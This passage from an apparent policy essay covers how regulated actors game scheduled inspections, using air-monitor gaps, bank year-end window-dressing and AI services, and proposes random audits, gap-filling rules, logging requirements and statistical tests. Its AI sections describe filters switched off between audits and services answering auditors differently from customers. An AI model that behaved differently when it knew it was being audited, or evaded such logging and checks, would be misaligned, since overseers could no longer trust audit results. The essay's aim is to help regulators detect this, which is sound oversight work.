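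Every policy caught simple drift, but the simulated company kept misreporting after it was caught. With four audits, it misreported by five points in eight unaudited rounds. Escalation halved this because, after the first detection, the auditor stayed for the rest of the period. Against off-audit drift, though, escalation did worse than auditing every third round, because the company reported honestly in rounds 4 and 8 and the auditor had no reason to return.

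Random selection also did nothing against off-audit drift when the company knew which rounds the auditor had drawn. Burnat and Davidson then kept the draw private and tested two strategies that did not depend on knowing it. A company that misreported in every round was caught in all 30 runs, on average in round 1.3. A company that guessed four audit rounds and reported honestly only in those was also caught in all 30 runs, on average in round 2.1.

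The private draw is effective against frequent misreporting, as the perfect detection rate shows, but a rare misreport would probably escape. A five-point misreport based on 1,000 people always exceeds the auditor's tolerance, so the guessing company could escape only by guessing all four rounds correctly, which has a 1 in 495 chance. A company that misreported in just one round would escape two times out of three.

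### Hiding a misreport in a small sample

Attrition escaped detection even in rounds that the auditor examined, so better timing can't prevent it. The auditor allows for chance variation, which is larger in small samples. If a company reports a share *p* based on *n* people, the auditor objects only when the report differs from the true value by more than

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a reported value of 50%, the tolerance is 3.1 points with a sample of 1,000 people but 9.8 points with 100. By shrinking the sample, the company can make a five-point exaggeration look like chance error. Even auditing every round wouldn't help, because the auditor judges each report separately.

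A minimum sample fixes this by limiting the tolerance. With 500 people the tolerance is 4.4 points, so the auditor can detect a five-point misreport. By the same formula, detecting a five-point misreport takes about 385 people, and a two-point one about 2,400. In the simulation, the auditor flags any report based on fewer than 500 people, so it would also flag an honest company with only 300 users. An auditor could combine several rounds for such a company. Four reports, each on 100 different people, would together have a tolerance of 4.9 points.

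An auditor also has to allow for false alarms, which become more likely with repeated audits. In a separate test, Burnat and Davidson simulated honest companies with ordinary sampling error, and four audits produced at least one false alarm in 17% to 20% of runs. A stricter threshold reduced this to between 4% and 6.5%, but delayed detection of cherry-picking from round 2.7 to round 4.2 when the auditor checked every third round.

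Burnat and Davidson's simulation uses only synthetic data, and they chose the sizes of the misreports and samples to make each mechanism visible. They assume that the auditor knows the true value exactly. They also include no payoffs, so the company neither profits from misreporting nor suffers from detection. The results can show which schedule would expose a particular strategy, but not which strategy a real company would choose or how common each strategy is.

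### What randomness costs

Choosing every visit at random ignores what inspectors already know, such as complaints they may have heard about a factory or a failing filter they may have noticed there last year. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in India that doubled how often inspectors visited factories. According to Makofske's summary, the factories noticed the extra scrutiny and received more citations, but average emissions didn't fall. One possible reason is that the worst polluters cause much of the pollution and inspectors would have visited them anyway, so the extra visits went to factories where they could do little to reduce it.

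Makofske similarly finds that Maricopa County could improve compliance with its existing staff by moving some routine inspections from low-risk kitchens with good records to higher-risk ones with serious violations. This needn't reveal any inspection dates, because the county can still draw each visit at random, with higher odds for the riskier kitchens and lower odds for the others.

Random visits also disrupt honest firms. If a firm has a 1-in-13 chance of a visit each week, about one visit in seven comes within two weeks of the last. The regulator will rarely learn much from the second visit, but the firm has to interrupt its work again. A surprise visit may not be possible if staff need a day's notice to prepare, for example by shutting down a machine so that someone can look inside.

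Some tests need the cooperation of the people they check. The particulate monitors in Zou's study used filters that staff had to collect and send to a laboratory, so the staff had to know the date. Zou doubts that a random calendar drawn up at the start of the year would stay hidden from local polluters, since local governments may be helping to coordinate the polluters' response. He suggests more frequent or continuous monitoring instead.

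Evaluators who need a version of an AI model without safeguards must get it from the developer, so they can't test it unannounced. But a regulator can use ordinary customer accounts on random days to check whether the filters that were on during the main test are still on.

### A rule for choosing

The regulator can publish its inspection dates if the firm couldn't fix a lapse before the inspector arrived. Regular dates are still reasonable if the firm could fix the lapse but it would leave traces that last until the next visit, such as records the firm can't rewrite or damage it can't quickly repair. Secret, randomly drawn dates are worthwhile when a firm can correct a lapse quickly and without a trace, as with a dirty worktop or a disabled AI filter.

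Before relying on secret inspection dates, the regulator should check that the chance of being caught and the penalty together outweigh what the firm saves by not complying. If they don't, it should concentrate its visits on a narrower period or duty, announce that choice, and choose the dates within it at random. It should also keep some visits for following up complaints and inspectors' suspicions. If it reserves one visit in four, each firm in the 52-week example receives an average of three random visits a year, and the chance of catching an eight-week lapse falls from 47% to 38%, a moderate loss in exchange for being able to follow up a good tip.

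For conduct that a firm can change quickly, the rule could read:

> 1. Each week, the regulator shall decide by a random draw whether to inspect each firm. It shall publish the odds, but not the results of the draw before the inspection begins.
> 2. The odds for a firm shall not fall because it has recently been inspected.
> 3. The regulator shall inspect every firm at least once a year.
> 4. The regulator may make further inspections in response to complaints or other evidence. These do not replace inspections under clause 1.
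> 5. The regulator shall report the results of inspections under clauses 1 and 4 separately.

The second clause prevents periods when a firm knows it won't be inspected. Without the fourth, a firm that had just had several visits over complaints might assume the regulator had used up its budget for the year. The fifth is needed because only the random visits are a fair sample of ordinary weeks. Inspectors follow up complaints where they expect to find problems, so those visits make the average firm look worse than it is.

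## Monitoring continuously and handling the gaps

With continuous monitoring, a regulator would not have to choose inspection dates. The actor would have no unwatched weeks in which to behave worse, so the record would show its average conduct over the whole year. Sensors already measure air pollution continuously in many places, and an AI developer's computers can log every request they receive.

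But monitors stop, leaving gaps in the record, and staff can tamper with them, for instance by feeding clean air into the inlet. Each instrument also measures only a few things in one place, so an agency that monitors its own air can put it where the air is good. Continuous monitoring also produces so many readings that even rare false alarms add up. If each hourly reading has a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off a false alarm, one monitor produces about nine false alarms a year and a network of a thousand produces almost 9,000. Gaps are the easiest of these problems to create, because staff only have to switch the monitor off, and to outsiders a deliberate gap looks like a breakdown.

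### Monitors that stop before the air gets worse

In the United States, state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether their own counties meet federal air pollution limits. If a county fails, its factories face expensive new requirements. The same agencies often forecast pollution, so they know when bad air is coming. The EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled data in a quarter. It ignores the missing days, in effect assuming that the air was no worse then than on recorded days.

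*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) starts with a gap in monitoring that looked suspicious. On September 9, 2013, two of the three lanes from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge closed for five days, in what turned out to be political revenge. A nearby monitor on the roof of the Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing from September 6 to 18, its longest gap in the decade since its installation. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The gap began three days before the traffic jams, so the EPA may well be right, unless someone who knew about the closure in advance stopped the monitor.

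Rather than try to settle this, the three economists tested whether the monitor tended to stop when the local government expected bad air. Agencies issue public alerts, often a day ahead, when they forecast unhealthy pollution. For 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, the economists compared the week around each alert with days further away. The monitor normally produced a reading on 88% of scheduled days, but on only about 78% in the weeks with alerts. The largest drop, of almost 29 percentage points, came on the day of the alert and the day before. To see whether luck could explain the pattern, they moved the 21 alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these trials produced a difference as large as the real one.

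They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, all meant to measure every day, using data from 2004 to 2015. The test flagged about 159 of them as having a statistically unusual pattern. Chance alone could produce up to 68 flags, so a flag doesn't prove wrongdoing at any particular monitor. But the excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts rather than more. Fourteen metropolitan areas had 60% of the flagged monitors. Phoenix, one of the fourteen, had 23 flagged out of 86, while Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few flagged ones. Within the same state, a monitor was 64% more likely to be flagged if its county was already violating federal limits.

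EPA officials suggested to the economists that the gaps could be innocent, since agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. This fits the timing, because the flagged monitors often began to miss readings days before the alert. It explains less well why the flagged monitors are concentrated in violating counties, although those counties may also maintain their equipment more carefully. Bad weather seems an unlikely cause, since Mu and colleagues couldn't predict the missing days from weather data. Whatever the motive, the record understates pollution if the missing days are dirtier than the others.

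The economists estimated the missing readings in two ways. The first averaged readings from other monitors within 20 miles, giving closer ones more weight, but it could estimate only 38.6% of the missing readings. The second used a model based partly on satellite data and covered every day. Under both methods, highly polluted days were more common among missing days than recorded ones at the flagged monitors, but not at other monitors. By the first method's estimates, fine particles exceeded 35 micrograms per cubic metre, the level of the daily limit, on 2.7% of the flagged monitors' missing days.

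The paper also calculates that the gaps lead to 7.6 avoidable deaths a year per flagged monitor, because the EPA would otherwise have forced some counties to clean up. This figure is very rough because it multiplies several estimates, one of which is only a correlation between the number of bad days and the chance that the EPA acts.

### What a missing day should cost

Suppose a monitor misses 22 days in a 90-day quarter (24.4%), which is within the allowance. Pollution is 10 on the 68 recorded days and 20 on the missing ones, and the limit for the quarterly mean is 12. The county passes with a reported mean of 10, even though the true mean is over the limit at (68 × 10 + 22 × 20)/90 = 12.4.

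A regulator can correct this by filling each gap with the highest recent reading, but the choice of "recent" is crucial.

| Treatment of the 22 missing days | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 10.0 | Pass |
| Fill with the quarter's highest reading, 10 | 10.0 | Pass |
| Fill with the highest reading from a period that includes bad days, 20 | 12.4 | Fail |

An agency that stops the monitor on every bad day has only good readings on record, so filling the gaps with the highest of them changes nothing. The regulator therefore has to use readings from a time when the monitor did record bad days, or from nearby monitors. If neither is possible, it can set a high default value. In the example, any value above 18.2 would make the county fail.

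The Acid Rain Program, an American scheme in which power plants trade permits to emit, makes missing data expensive. Plants have to measure their emissions continuously. According to Mu and colleagues, if a plant's monitor captures less than 90% of hourly sulphur dioxide readings, the programme replaces a missing value with the highest one from the previous 720 hours. A gap can therefore use up permits that the plant could have sold. Mu and colleagues link the programme's near-perfect compliance record to this rule, though that is hard to prove.

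Filling gaps with the highest past reading still leaves the agency one reason to stop the monitor. If the previous maximum was 20 and the agency expects 40 tomorrow because of a wildfire, a gap will count as only 20. Stopping the monitor also keeps the 40 off the record, where it would raise the value used to fill later gaps. The regulator can prevent this by using a nearby monitor's reading for that day whenever it is higher.

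In the paper's theoretical model, an agency that wants to minimise its costs will report every bad day only if one more missing day costs it at least as much as taking the reading plus the penalty for revealing one more bad day. If a reading costs $100 and another recorded bad day adds $5,000 in expected penalties, a missing day has to cost at least $5,100. Under the American rules, a missing day within the 25% allowance costs nothing. A county that goes over the allowance becomes "unclassifiable", and in practice the EPA treats it like a county that complies. The EPA can still find a violation from as few as 11 daily readings of fine particles in a quarter, so hiding some bad days helps an agency only if the remaining readings don't show a violation.

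Filling every gap with a high value can also penalize a site for an honest breakdown. A cleaner site might have 85 days at 10 and five at 20, for a true mean of 10.6. If a fault wipes out nine ordinary days and the regulator fills them with 20, the mean rises to 11.6 and the site still passes. With 14 such days, the mean is 12.1 and the site fails. A regulator could soften the rule by filling the first three missing days in a quarter with an ordinary value. An agency would then hide its three worst days, but in the original example the mean would still be 12.1, and the site would fail.

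The more heavily a rule penalizes gaps, the more tempting it is to invent readings. American agencies have to check their gas monitors every two weeks by exposing them to a gas of known concentration. If an ozone monitor reads more than 7% too high, the agency discards all its data since the last successful check. These checks make it riskier to invent or distort readings, but the discarded data should count as a gap. Otherwise, an agency could erase two weeks of high pollution readings by letting a check fail.

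### Banks on the last day of the year

Banks record their business every day, but supervisors have often relied on figures from a few known dates. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, identifies banks so large and connected that their failure could endanger the global financial system. These banks must hold extra capital, and the amount depends on a score that has been based on year-end figures. A bank can lower its score by shrinking temporarily in late December, for example by closing derivatives contracts, and growing again in January. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) calls this window-dressing "unacceptable" and warns that it can disrupt financial markets.

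Banks may also have ordinary reasons to do less business at the end of December. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, the Committee's research attributes about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window-dressing. The adjustments were especially large in derivatives.

In March 2024, the Basel Committee (2024) proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year. An analyst quoted by Retail Banker International said the Committee was considering month-end, quarter-end and daily figures and preferred daily ones. To see how much this choice matters, suppose a bank normally has $1,000 billion of business but cuts it to $800 billion for five working days at a time, in a year of 250 working days.

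| Basis of the score | Reported size if the bank shrinks only in December | Reported size if it shrinks at every quarter-end |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end | $800 billion | $800 billion |
| Average of 4 quarter-ends | $950 billion | $800 billion |
| Average of 12 month-ends | $983 billion | $933 billion |
| Daily average | $996 billion | $984 billion |

If a rule averages quarter-end figures, the bank has to shrink four times a year instead of once to get the same benefit, which deters the bank only if shrinking is expensive. A daily average would require it to actually be smaller for most of the year to report a smaller size.

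The banks' main objection is cost. The International Banking Federation (2024) opposed both daily and monthly averaging on operational and cost-benefit grounds. It suggested using quarterly averages from existing reports instead, and having supervisors talk to the banks that caused concern. The table shows that the cheapest kind of average also leaves the most room for timing. But WSBI (2024), which represents savings and retail banks, said the proposed changes would improve the framework.

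On October 16, 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window-dressing and a consultation on the rest of the scoring method. National authorities still have to write such standards into their own rules. The Federal Reserve had already proposed averaging some American indicators that it now measures on a single date each year, and it took comments until June 18, 2026. In December, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) still described the effect of the Fed's reforms as a possibility.

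In SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, American trade groups ask the Fed to average the face value of privately traded derivatives from monthly rather than daily figures. Banks periodically cancel contracts that offset each other, and the groups argue that daily figures would exaggerate exposure by including contracts that build up between cancellations. This is a fair criticism of face value as a measure of risk, but month-end figures give banks a reason to schedule every cancellation just before the end of the month. To limit both reporting costs and strategic timing, a regulator could pick 12 days at random after the year ends and request figures only for those days, provided that banks can reconstruct the figures for any day.

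Some other banking rules still require measurements only on known dates. According to Mint's *RBI rolls out tighter capital adequacy norms for banks from April 2027*, Indian banks will have to keep their capital above 3.5% or 4% of total exposure "at all times". But they will have to calculate the ratio only at the end of each quarter, or four days a year, unless they choose to use daily or monthly averages with the central bank's approval.

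### What an AI developer should log

An AI service can produce its own record as it runs. To reveal strategic timing, the record should contain at least the following:

- Configuration: which snapshot, system prompt, filters and tools were in use, and when each changed.
- Safeguards: whether every required filter ran on each request and what it decided, without the text of the request.
- Content: the full text of a small random sample of conversations.
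- Internal use: what staff and AI agents did with unreleased models, and what the agents had permission to do.
- Gaps: when a filter or the log itself stopped, when it started again, and why.

A developer can then report what share of its traffic the log covers, if it has an independent total to compare the log with. For paying customers, that total could be the number of requests billed, and for internal use, the computing power consumed. Brundage and colleagues call tracking computing power "compute accounting" and want it mainly to uncover training runs or uses that a company hasn't disclosed. They warn that it is technically hard, and that auditors at the lower levels of assurance will probably have to take a company's word for how it uses its computers.

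One coverage figure for the whole company can be misleading. If internal use makes up 1% of requests, a developer that logs none of it can still report 99% coverage, even though that 1% may include requests to its riskiest unreleased models. Developers should therefore report coverage separately for the public, business customers and their own staff.

Some business customers may have contracts that forbid the developer to keep their conversations. Suppose they account for 5% of requests, and one in 500 of the answers they receive is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 for everyone else. A report that leaves them out gives a rate of one in 10,000, but the true rate is almost twice as high. The developer can still monitor these customers without storing their conversations. A filter can check each request as it arrives and add its decision to a running count, and the developer can then delete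 the text. If a contract rules out even this, the requests should still count in the total, and the regulator can assume that their rate of harmful answers is the highest found among similar customers.

Whether the service may continue without its filters during an outage should be decided in advance. Stopping it is safer, but a hospital or emergency service might depend on it. If it continues, the rate of harmful answers in the test with safeguards removed is a realistic estimate for the gap. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful with the filters on and one in 100 with them off. A three-hour outage in a 720-hour month then raises the month's rate by about 41%, assuming steady traffic. Treating the outage as missing data would leave that increase out of the reported rate.

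Regulators can check whether a log is complete by sending harmless requests from ordinary accounts at random times and later looking for them in the log. If the log omits 5% of requests at random, 60 such tests have a 95% chance of exposing at least one omission. The accounts should include different types of customer, because the omissions may affect only one type. Filing a hash of each day's log with the regulator also makes later edits detectable, but it can't reveal requests that the developer never logged.

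The alert study suggests another check. A regulator could list the days when a developer had reason to expect trouble, such as the days after users publish a new way around its filters. If the log has many more gaps around those days than around randomly chosen ones, the regulator should ask why. The explanation may be innocent, since a surge of unusual requests can overload a logging system.

Nobody can read every conversation on a popular service. An auditor who reads 3,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a problem that affects one in 1,000. To have the same chance of finding a problem that affects one in 100,000, the auditor would have to read about 300,000. Software therefore has to screen most of the conversations, while people read the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest to see what it misses.

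### Privacy and trade secrets

A complete log of conversations would be dangerous, because people discuss their health, work and families with chatbots. Auditors can find most timing problems from the configuration and safeguard entries, which needn't contain any conversation text. A developer could keep those entries for a year. It could also remove the names from a random sample of conversations and keep that text for only a few weeks. Auditors would miss some rare events this way, but keeping every conversation would put every user's privacy at risk to catch a few more.

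Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some data, trade-secret protection limits how widely a company can share information, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing it. They suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, dividing sensitive material among different auditors, and using AI to summarise what the auditors can't see directly. A company can also register hashes of its system prompts, which would show outsiders when a prompt changed without revealing its text.

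Technology for testing a model while protecting both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets is at an early stage. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system called PySyft, which runs the evaluation inside a sealed part of a computer chip, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

Companies will sometimes have good reasons to withhold information from auditors. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. This applies the Acid Rain principle to documents, because the company can no longer benefit from withholding them.

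A rule on logs could read:

> 1. The developer shall record, for every request, which snapshot answered it and whether each required filter ran. It shall report coverage separately for the public, business customers and internal use.
> 2. Requests whose text the developer may not keep still count towards the total.
> 3. If the developer cannot show that a required filter ran, the regulator shall assume the rate of harmful answers found in the latest test without safeguards.
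> 4. If the filter ran but its decisions are missing, the regulator shall assume the highest daily rate of the past 12 months.
> 5. If decisions are missing for more than 1% of requests in a month, clause 3 applies to those requests instead of clause 4.
> 6. The developer shall file a hash of each day's log with the regulator by the end of the next working day.

Without the fifth clause, a developer could lose the records of its decisions on every bad day and have no high rate on record, like the air monitor that recorded only tens. The 1% limit leaves room for ordinary faults, and a regulator could adjust the limit once it knows how often they occur.

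### Matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change

Not everything needs continuous monitoring. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. Their survey of existing practice shows how much of this was already happening in December 2025.

| What changes | Proposed check | Practice in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
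| Governance, safety culture, security | Thorough review once or twice a year | Outside assessors paid little attention to governance and safety culture |
| Training runs, releases, incidents | Review after each event | Some voluntary outside tests, mostly of models |
| Settings and behaviour in service | Continuous automated monitoring with alerts | Outside assessments were one-off snapshots |

The paper also proposes live certification. A certificate would list the model version, safety settings and method of deployment it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if any of these changed materially. Information security and aviation already have similar arrangements, but AI companies change their products far more often, and nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

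Only the lowest of the paper's four levels of assurance corresponds to existing practice, and examples of it are few. The authors count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. The second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, includes only limited continuous monitoring. Monitoring over several years belongs to the third level, which they consider not yet feasible and expect to cost several million dollars a year. OpenAI's pilot of embedded evaluators began after the survey and may bring some outside checks closer to daily development work.

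Checking things only as often as they usually change isn't enough against strategic timing, because a developer could leave a filter alone for a year and then start turning it off for two hours a night. If the filter was always off from 2 am to 4 am, a daily test at noon would miss it every time. A test at a random time each day would have a one-in-12 chance of detecting the gap on any given day, and about a 93% chance of detecting it at least once in 30 days.

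## Checking whether the auditor saw ordinary behaviour

Once a regulator has a set of audit results, it can check whether they describe ordinary conduct. It doesn't need to know how the actor learned the dates, or whether it learned them at all. The check has four steps:

1. Find a measure of the same conduct that the actor doesn't control and that also covers unwatched periods.
2. Compare watched with unwatched periods, using that measure for both.
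3. Look for innocent causes of any gap, such as season, weekday or weather.
4. Decide what the remaining gap justifies.

The independent measure has to cover both kinds of period because two instruments can give different readings even on the same day. The measure may also exaggerate or understate the harm. NPR's *Air pollution spiked after the Trump administration stopped embassy monitoring* (2026) describes work by Zoey Yiyuan Zhou and colleagues on 46 cities where American embassies stopped publishing air readings in March 2025. Satellite measurements of pollution rose by 24% to 33% within months, but the researchers estimate that this corresponds to only about 4% more fine particles in the air people breathe. A regulator should work out this conversion before deciding how serious a gap is.

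### The EPA's watchdog looks for a gap

Zou's study prompted the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, to run its own check on the national network of fine-particle monitors. *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) used daily pollution estimates for each square kilometre, based on satellite images, weather and ground readings. For 1,187 sites between 2014 and 2020, it compared the estimates for days when a site was recording with those for days when it was offline.

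Pollution was about 4% (0.28 micrograms per cubic metre) higher when daily monitors were offline, and about 9% (0.60 micrograms per cubic metre) higher when monitors on a one-in-three-day schedule were offline. The result for one-in-six-day monitors was inconclusive.

A national average can't show where the gaps are, so the office also tested 877 sites individually. Air was significantly worse during offline periods at 151 of 423 intermittent sites (35.7%), compared with 22 of 609 daily sites (3.6%). (Sites that changed schedule appear in both groups.) The office calculated that 31 of these 173 sites (18%) would go from meeting the annual standard of 9 micrograms to failing it if their gaps were taken into account.

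This took 1,032 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 52 of them would show a difference by chance even if there were none. The office therefore used the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at about 5%, but it also misses some real differences. With the usual threshold, the office would have listed 230 intermittent sites and 71 daily ones.

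Sites with dirtier air on monitored days are a useful check, because nobody gains by creating that pattern. Only 17 intermittent sites had significantly worse air when they were recording, while 151 had significantly worse air when they were offline. For daily sites, the corresponding numbers were 24 and 22. Luck and ordinary disturbances could therefore explain the gaps at daily sites, but they would have to be very one-sided to explain those at intermittent sites.

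### How much of the gap could be innocent

The EPA's calendar includes each day of the week equally often, so weekday traffic can't explain a gap at the intermittent sites. If a site runs all year, season can't explain much of the gap either, because sampling every third day covers the seasons evenly.

Daily monitors differ because they go offline only when something breaks or needs maintenance, and those days can cluster. Suppose a monitor misses 60 days in five years, and seven of them fall in a week of wildfire smoke. If ordinary air measures 8 and the smoke measures 80, the missing days average 16.4, about twice the normal level, even though nobody timed the outages. The office didn't exclude wildfires, and its national comparison didn't adjust for weather or nearby industry. It suspects that wildfires mostly push the difference the other way, because the EPA ignores such events when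 it judges compliance and agencies have no reason to hide them.

The dataset also isn't fully independent, because its estimates are partly based on readings from ground monitors. If the estimates tend to be slightly lower when a nearby monitor is recording, a gap would appear even if the air hadn't changed. The results also differ from those of Zou, who used only satellite readings and found almost no gap around one-in-three-day sites. Conduct may have changed since 2013, when Zou's data end, but the disagreement is a good reason to repeat the national comparison without the ground readings.

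The 18% figure depends on how the office adjusted each site's average. Suppose a site's readings average 8.8 and the air is 0.6 worse when the monitor is offline. A monitor that runs every third day misses two-thirds of the days, so the true average is 8.8 + 0.4 = 9.2, and the site fails. If the monitor runs daily but misses one day in ten, the true average is 8.86, and the site passes. The office doesn't give its formula. If it added the whole gap to every site's average, its count of 31 sites is too high, and the eight daily sites among them are especially doubtful.

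The EPA told the office that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it didn't share those analyses. A preliminary EPA study from 2022 had found no general tendency for monitors to miss polluted days, though it found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites were missing more data on highly polluted days than on others.

The EPA Office of Inspector General states that its analyses do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site, but it describes one case with more direct evidence. In 2017, Texas supplied a company with readings from a state air monitor every five minutes, and a national news organisation later reported an allegation that the company used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma gave one of the company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation. Investigators could test such a claim by comparing the times of the readings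 with the plant's production records, but they could not test it with national averages.

### What the EPA has done since

The office recommended that the EPA give the monitoring calendar only to the agencies and laboratories that need it, and that it regularly screen the network with independent measures and follow up on suspicious sites. The EPA disputed the findings but agreed to both recommendations.

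It had already decided in December 2024 not to publish the 2025 calendar, and it has promised not to publish later ones. This may achieve little by itself, because if the monitors still run every third day, anyone with an old calendar can work out the new dates by counting.

The EPA promised an internal screening tool for fine particles by January 30, 2026. In an interview that month, Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), Paul Bergstrand of the Inspector General's office couldn't say whether the EPA was using such tools.

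Screening would help because the EPA can examine only a tiny share of the data by hand. In a 2024 audit of the agency that monitors the San Francisco Bay Area, EPA staff picked about 20 data points for detailed review. The office estimates that over the three years such an audit covers, the agency submits about 446,000 entries for fine particles alone, including almost 3,000 codes that explain missing readings. A screening tool can help staff choose which 20 data points to ask about, though it can't determine why a reading is missing.

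### Asking as an auditor and as a customer

To check whether an AI service behaves differently under audit, an auditor can send the same questions through an official audit account and through ordinary customer accounts, then compare the shares of unsafe answers. User complaints are a poor substitute because users ask different questions from the auditor's.

The auditor should send requests from the audit account and ordinary accounts in random order, so that an unannounced update during the test affects both equally. The accounts also need the same settings and no earlier conversations that the system might remember. Even then, two customers may get different answers because the company is trying out a new version on some customers, so the auditor should also compare ordinary accounts with each other. If they differ from each other as much as they differ from the audit account, there is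 no sign of special treatment.

Suppose that 2% of answers to the auditor are unsafe, but 4% of answers to customers. The number of questions needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power). The result is 7.84 × 0.058/0.0004, or about 1,140 questions in each group. The auditor would expect around 23 unsafe answers in one group and 46 in the other. Even with this many questions, the test would miss the gap one time in five.

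| Unsafe answers to the auditor | Unsafe answers to customers | Questions in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 11,700 |
| 0.02% | 0.04% | 118,000 |

When failures become ten times rarer, the test needs about ten times as many questions, so direct comparison is impractical for the rarest failures, which are often the most serious. An auditor can instead choose difficult questions that the system often gets wrong, which require only a small sample, as the top row suggests. The failure rates will no longer describe ordinary use, but a difference between the two accounts is still informative. To check a particular filter, the auditor can send harmless text that the filter is known to block. Twenty such messages may be enough to show that the filter is on for one account and off for the other.

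Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor who runs it every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the company treats everyone alike. Dividing the 5% by 12 solves this, but each monthly test then needs about 2,000 questions in each group instead of 1,140. Checking the results before all the answers are in also raises the risk. If the auditor checks ten times as the answers arrive and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. The auditor should decide the number of questions and the number of checks before starting.

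### Testing whether two services run the same model

An auditor can also check whether two accounts reach the same model with a method that doesn't require judging which answers are unsafe, such as a permutation test. The auditor sends 50 short prompts to each account, repeating each prompt 20 times because answers vary. The auditor then calculates how much the two sets of answers differ, for instance by comparing how often each answer appears.

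To estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, the auditor shuffles the labels showing which account gave which answer and recalculates the difference. Labels are shuffled only among answers to the same prompt. The auditor does this 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than 950 of the shuffled differences, it is significant at the 5% level.

This test works with harmless prompts and may need far fewer answers than comparing rare failures would. If a trusted outsider can run the snapshot that the auditor tested, they can use the same method to compare it with the public service.

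A difference between the accounts' answers doesn't show which account gets the safer ones. A new system prompt, or a shortcut that saves computing power, can change the wording without making the service more dangerous. Matching answers don't prove that the accounts get equal treatment either, because a filter that acts only on dangerous requests would leave harmless answers unchanged. The test is most useful for deciding where to run the more expensive safety comparison.

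### Why the auditor needs private knowledge

Sometimes an auditor can't pose as a customer. To audit a lender, for instance, it may have to submit a list of imaginary applicants through a channel the lender provides. The lender then knows which decisions the auditor will see.

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) examine what an auditor can do in this position. Their auditor checks whether the system gives two groups the same share of favourable decisions and whether its answers look like those of an honest system. The second check requires some prior knowledge of what honest answers look like. For example, the auditor could use a set of cases with known correct answers and treat a system that gets too many wrong as suspicious.

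A public test set fails because the company can use it too. The company can search for answers that are equal across the groups and contain few enough errors to seem plausible, then give those to the auditor while treating its customers as before. The paper proves that this is always possible if the company knows exactly what the auditor considers plausible, provided that a fair system could meet those expectations.

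If the correct answers are private, the company has to guess which changes will look like errors. In the paper, its best approach is to change as few of its real answers as possible. How much it can hide depends largely on how many errors the auditor tolerates. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 cases in two equal groups, and an honest system gets 150 wrong. If the auditor tolerates 180 errors, the company can make 30 correct answers wrong in one group without detection, hiding a difference of six percentage points. If an honest system gets only 20 wrong and the auditor tolerates 25, the company can hide a difference of one point. Any change that happens to correct an error lets the company make one more correct answer wrong.

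In the experiments, models used American census data to predict whether people had jobs, and photographs of celebrities to predict features such as a smile. The simulated companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 points between groups. As the researchers increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases, the difference a company could hide shrank towards zero for smiles, which the models could recognise reliably. In the other cases shown, companies could still hide some of the difference even in the largest audits.

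Private answers can also fail when the auditor's own correct answers are perfectly equal across the groups. A company that makes its answers equal then brings them closer to the auditor's, so the method has no chance of exposing it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also assume that the auditor never mistakes an honest company for a dishonest one, but a real auditor has to choose how much difference to tolerate without being sure that every honest company will pass.

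### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

In the method Godinot and colleagues proposed in August 2026, the company knows it is being audited but not which of its answers the auditor will check. The company and the auditor first agree on a long list of cases. The company answers them all and sends the auditor a hash of the answers, so the company can't change them later. The auditor then picks some cases at random and retrieves only those answers.

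Using a technique called private information retrieval, the auditor sends an encrypted request for one position in the table of answers. The company's computer runs the same calculation over the whole table whichever position the auditor requested, and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. The company therefore doesn't learn which answers the auditor chose, and the auditor learns no more about the system than it would in an ordinary audit of the same size.

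The cryptography takes little time. Each retrieval took about a thousandth of a second from a 128-kilobyte table and under four seconds from an eight-gigabyte one. Answering the longer list is likely to take the most work. In one of the paper's examples, a company has to answer 2,000 cases so that the auditor can hide which 400 it reads.

But the company still knows the full list, and it could answer all of it with a fairer or more careful system than its customers get. The auditor therefore includes a few "canaries", which are cases where it already knows the company's ordinary answer, perhaps from a customer account. If the company changes one of these, the auditor notices. The chance of catching the company with *k* canaries is

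1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*N*)ᵏ

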